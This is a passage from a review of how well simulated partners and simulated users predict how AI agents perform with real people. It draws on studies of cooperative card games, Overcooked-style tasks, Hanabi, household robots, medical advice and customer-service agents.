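The study will have 40 trained agents, so the researchers could measure each agent's cross-play score and correlate it with the average score of the ten people who played with it. With 40 agents, a rank correlation above about 0.26 would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Averages over ten people will be noisy, but this test would still be far more informative than comparing the averages of the four agent types. Calculating the correlation within each type would also help, since a developer often has to choose between training runs of the same method.

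### Programs that agree on the wrong convention

A high cross-play score may mean only that programs have settled on the same convention, and people may expect the opposite one. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case in a small card game. Two players each hold five face-up cards, each with a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. One player knows which of the partner's cards is the target and shows one of their own cards as a hint. The partner then guesses the target, and both score a point if the guess is right. Random play succeeds 28% of the time.

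Separate training runs of a network that compares the features of the cards with those of each possible move fell into two groups. Agents in one group hint with the card most similar to the target, as a person would, while agents in the other choose the least similar card. The researchers also set up a simpler position with two cards per hand, in which the hinter held an exact copy of the target. Hinters from the second group never showed the copy, and partners from the same group still guessed correctly every time.

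| Agents | Cross-play within the group | With hints from people |
|---|---|---|
| Similar-card group | 77% | 77% |
| Dissimilar-card group | 71% | Not tested |
| Standard network | 27% | Barely above chance |

For the similar-card group, the cross-play score predicted the human result almost exactly. The human hints came from 10 students who each gave 15, and other students guessed correctly from the same hints 75% of the time. The agents also did better with hints from students whom other people understood easily. The dissimilar-card group scored nearly as well in cross-play but would presumably misread most human hints. In a second version of the game, where the cards have numbers from 0 to 19, it scored slightly higher in cross-play than the similar-card group, 93% to 92%.

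Agents from the two groups score close to zero when paired, which reveals the conflict. But a developer who trains only a few agents may never see it. If the two groups are equally common, three training runs will all produce agents from the dissimilar-card group one time in eight, and those agents would cooperate very well with each other. Testing them with even one human player would expose the problem within a few hints.

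### Matching failures

To check whether a simulated test predicts failures, a tester has to compare the failures themselves as well as the scores. The tester can list the failures that occur with simulated partners and those that occur with people, then calculate what share of the simulated failures also happen with people and what share of the failures seen with people had already appeared in simulation. If the first share is low, developers waste time on problems nobody will have. A low second share is more serious before a release, because it means the simulation missed many of the failures that people will encounter.

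Kang and colleagues describe one such failure in Counter Circuit. A person passed an ingredient across the counter, but the self-play agent ignored it, collided with the person and kept working alone. Their own agent took the ingredient and completed the delivery. This difference would not appear in tests with a simulated partner that never passes anything. Recording human games in this much detail takes little extra work once people have been recruited, and each failure can become a new unit test.

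### Scores and preferences can diverge

Even a perfect forecast of an agent's score with people would not show whether they will want to work with it. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), participants played Hanabi with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules, and with an agent that had learned through Other-Play, without knowing which was which. The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the agents' scores with people, but participants clearly preferred SmartBot and rated it higher on nearly every subjective measure, including trust, teamwork and how well they understood its play.

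Later studies have asked people about their experience in several ways.

| Study | What participants rated | Result for the agent with the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | How well they and the agent coordinated | Highest rating |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | Workload, trust, fluency, coordination and satisfaction, with a question about frustration | Trust and fluency significantly higher than for one of its two rivals |
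| Yang and colleagues | Six qualities, including predictability and adaptability, and a ranking by ease of cooperation | Highest in all six, and most often ranked first |

Here preferences mostly followed the scores, perhaps because the best agents were well ahead and participants could see how much they had delivered. When scores are close, as in the Hanabi study, people may care more about whether they can understand the agent. Even a clear lead in score does not guarantee that people will like playing with an agent, as the frustration ratings for GOAT showed.

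Studies that collect ratings also need to recruit extra participants, because exclusions can shrink the sample. The TALENTS study recruited 119 people but excluded inactive players and anyone who failed the attention checks. The reported degrees of freedom imply that about 86 people remained in the score analysis and about 64 in the ratings analysis. The study found no significant difference in trust between TALENTS and GAMMA, but this may be due to the smaller sample.

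Simmons and colleagues plan to ask participants to rank the four agents by how successful the partnership felt, and to say whether they would rather play alone. The second question is particularly useful for deciding whether to release an agent, because even the best of the four can be worse than playing alone.

### Household robots

Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023) made a comparison outside these games, using Habitat 3.0, a simulator of homes in which robots and people share tasks. They trained robots in the simulator to help a simulated person tidy a house by moving objects to their proper places. Real people then controlled the human figure and did the same job alone or with one of two robots. Because the people and robots interacted only in the simulated house, the study tested the simulated person's behaviour and not the physical realism of the robot.

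The researchers concluded that tests with simulated people can indicate how robots will rank with real people. That is a reasonable reading of their results, but they compared only two robots, so the rankings would agree half the time by chance. The study is better evidence that robots trained with simulated people can be useful to real people.

### Language models in the role of the user

Developers of chatbots and software agents increasingly use a language model to simulate the user. The simulated user makes errors similar to those of a behavior-cloned partner in Overcooked, but the consequences can be more serious.

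In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave each of 1,298 people one of ten medical scenarios and asked them to identify possible conditions and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance. Some had help from a language model, and a control group used whatever sources they liked. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people working with them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

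The study used models from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing information. But the gap arose largely in the conversation between person and model, which is the part a simulated user is supposed to reproduce. A simulated patient that lists every symptom clearly removes the difficulty real patients have in doing so.

Simulated users can make an agent look better or worse than it is. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri et al., 2026) compared simulated customers with real people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria in online-shopping tasks, in which a customer and a customer-service agent must work together to change an order or arrange a return. Simulated customers overstated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Changing the language model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate by up to nine percentage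 points, which is enough to reverse the ranking of two agents with similar success rates.

Training simulated users on records of real conversations can bring their results closer to people's. For *ChatBench* (2025), Chang, Anderson and Hofman collected more than 7,000 conversations in which people answered test questions with a model's help. A model's accuracy when working alone did not reliably predict the accuracy of people using it. When they trained a simulated user on some of these conversations, the correlation between its results and people's on new questions rose by more than 20 points.
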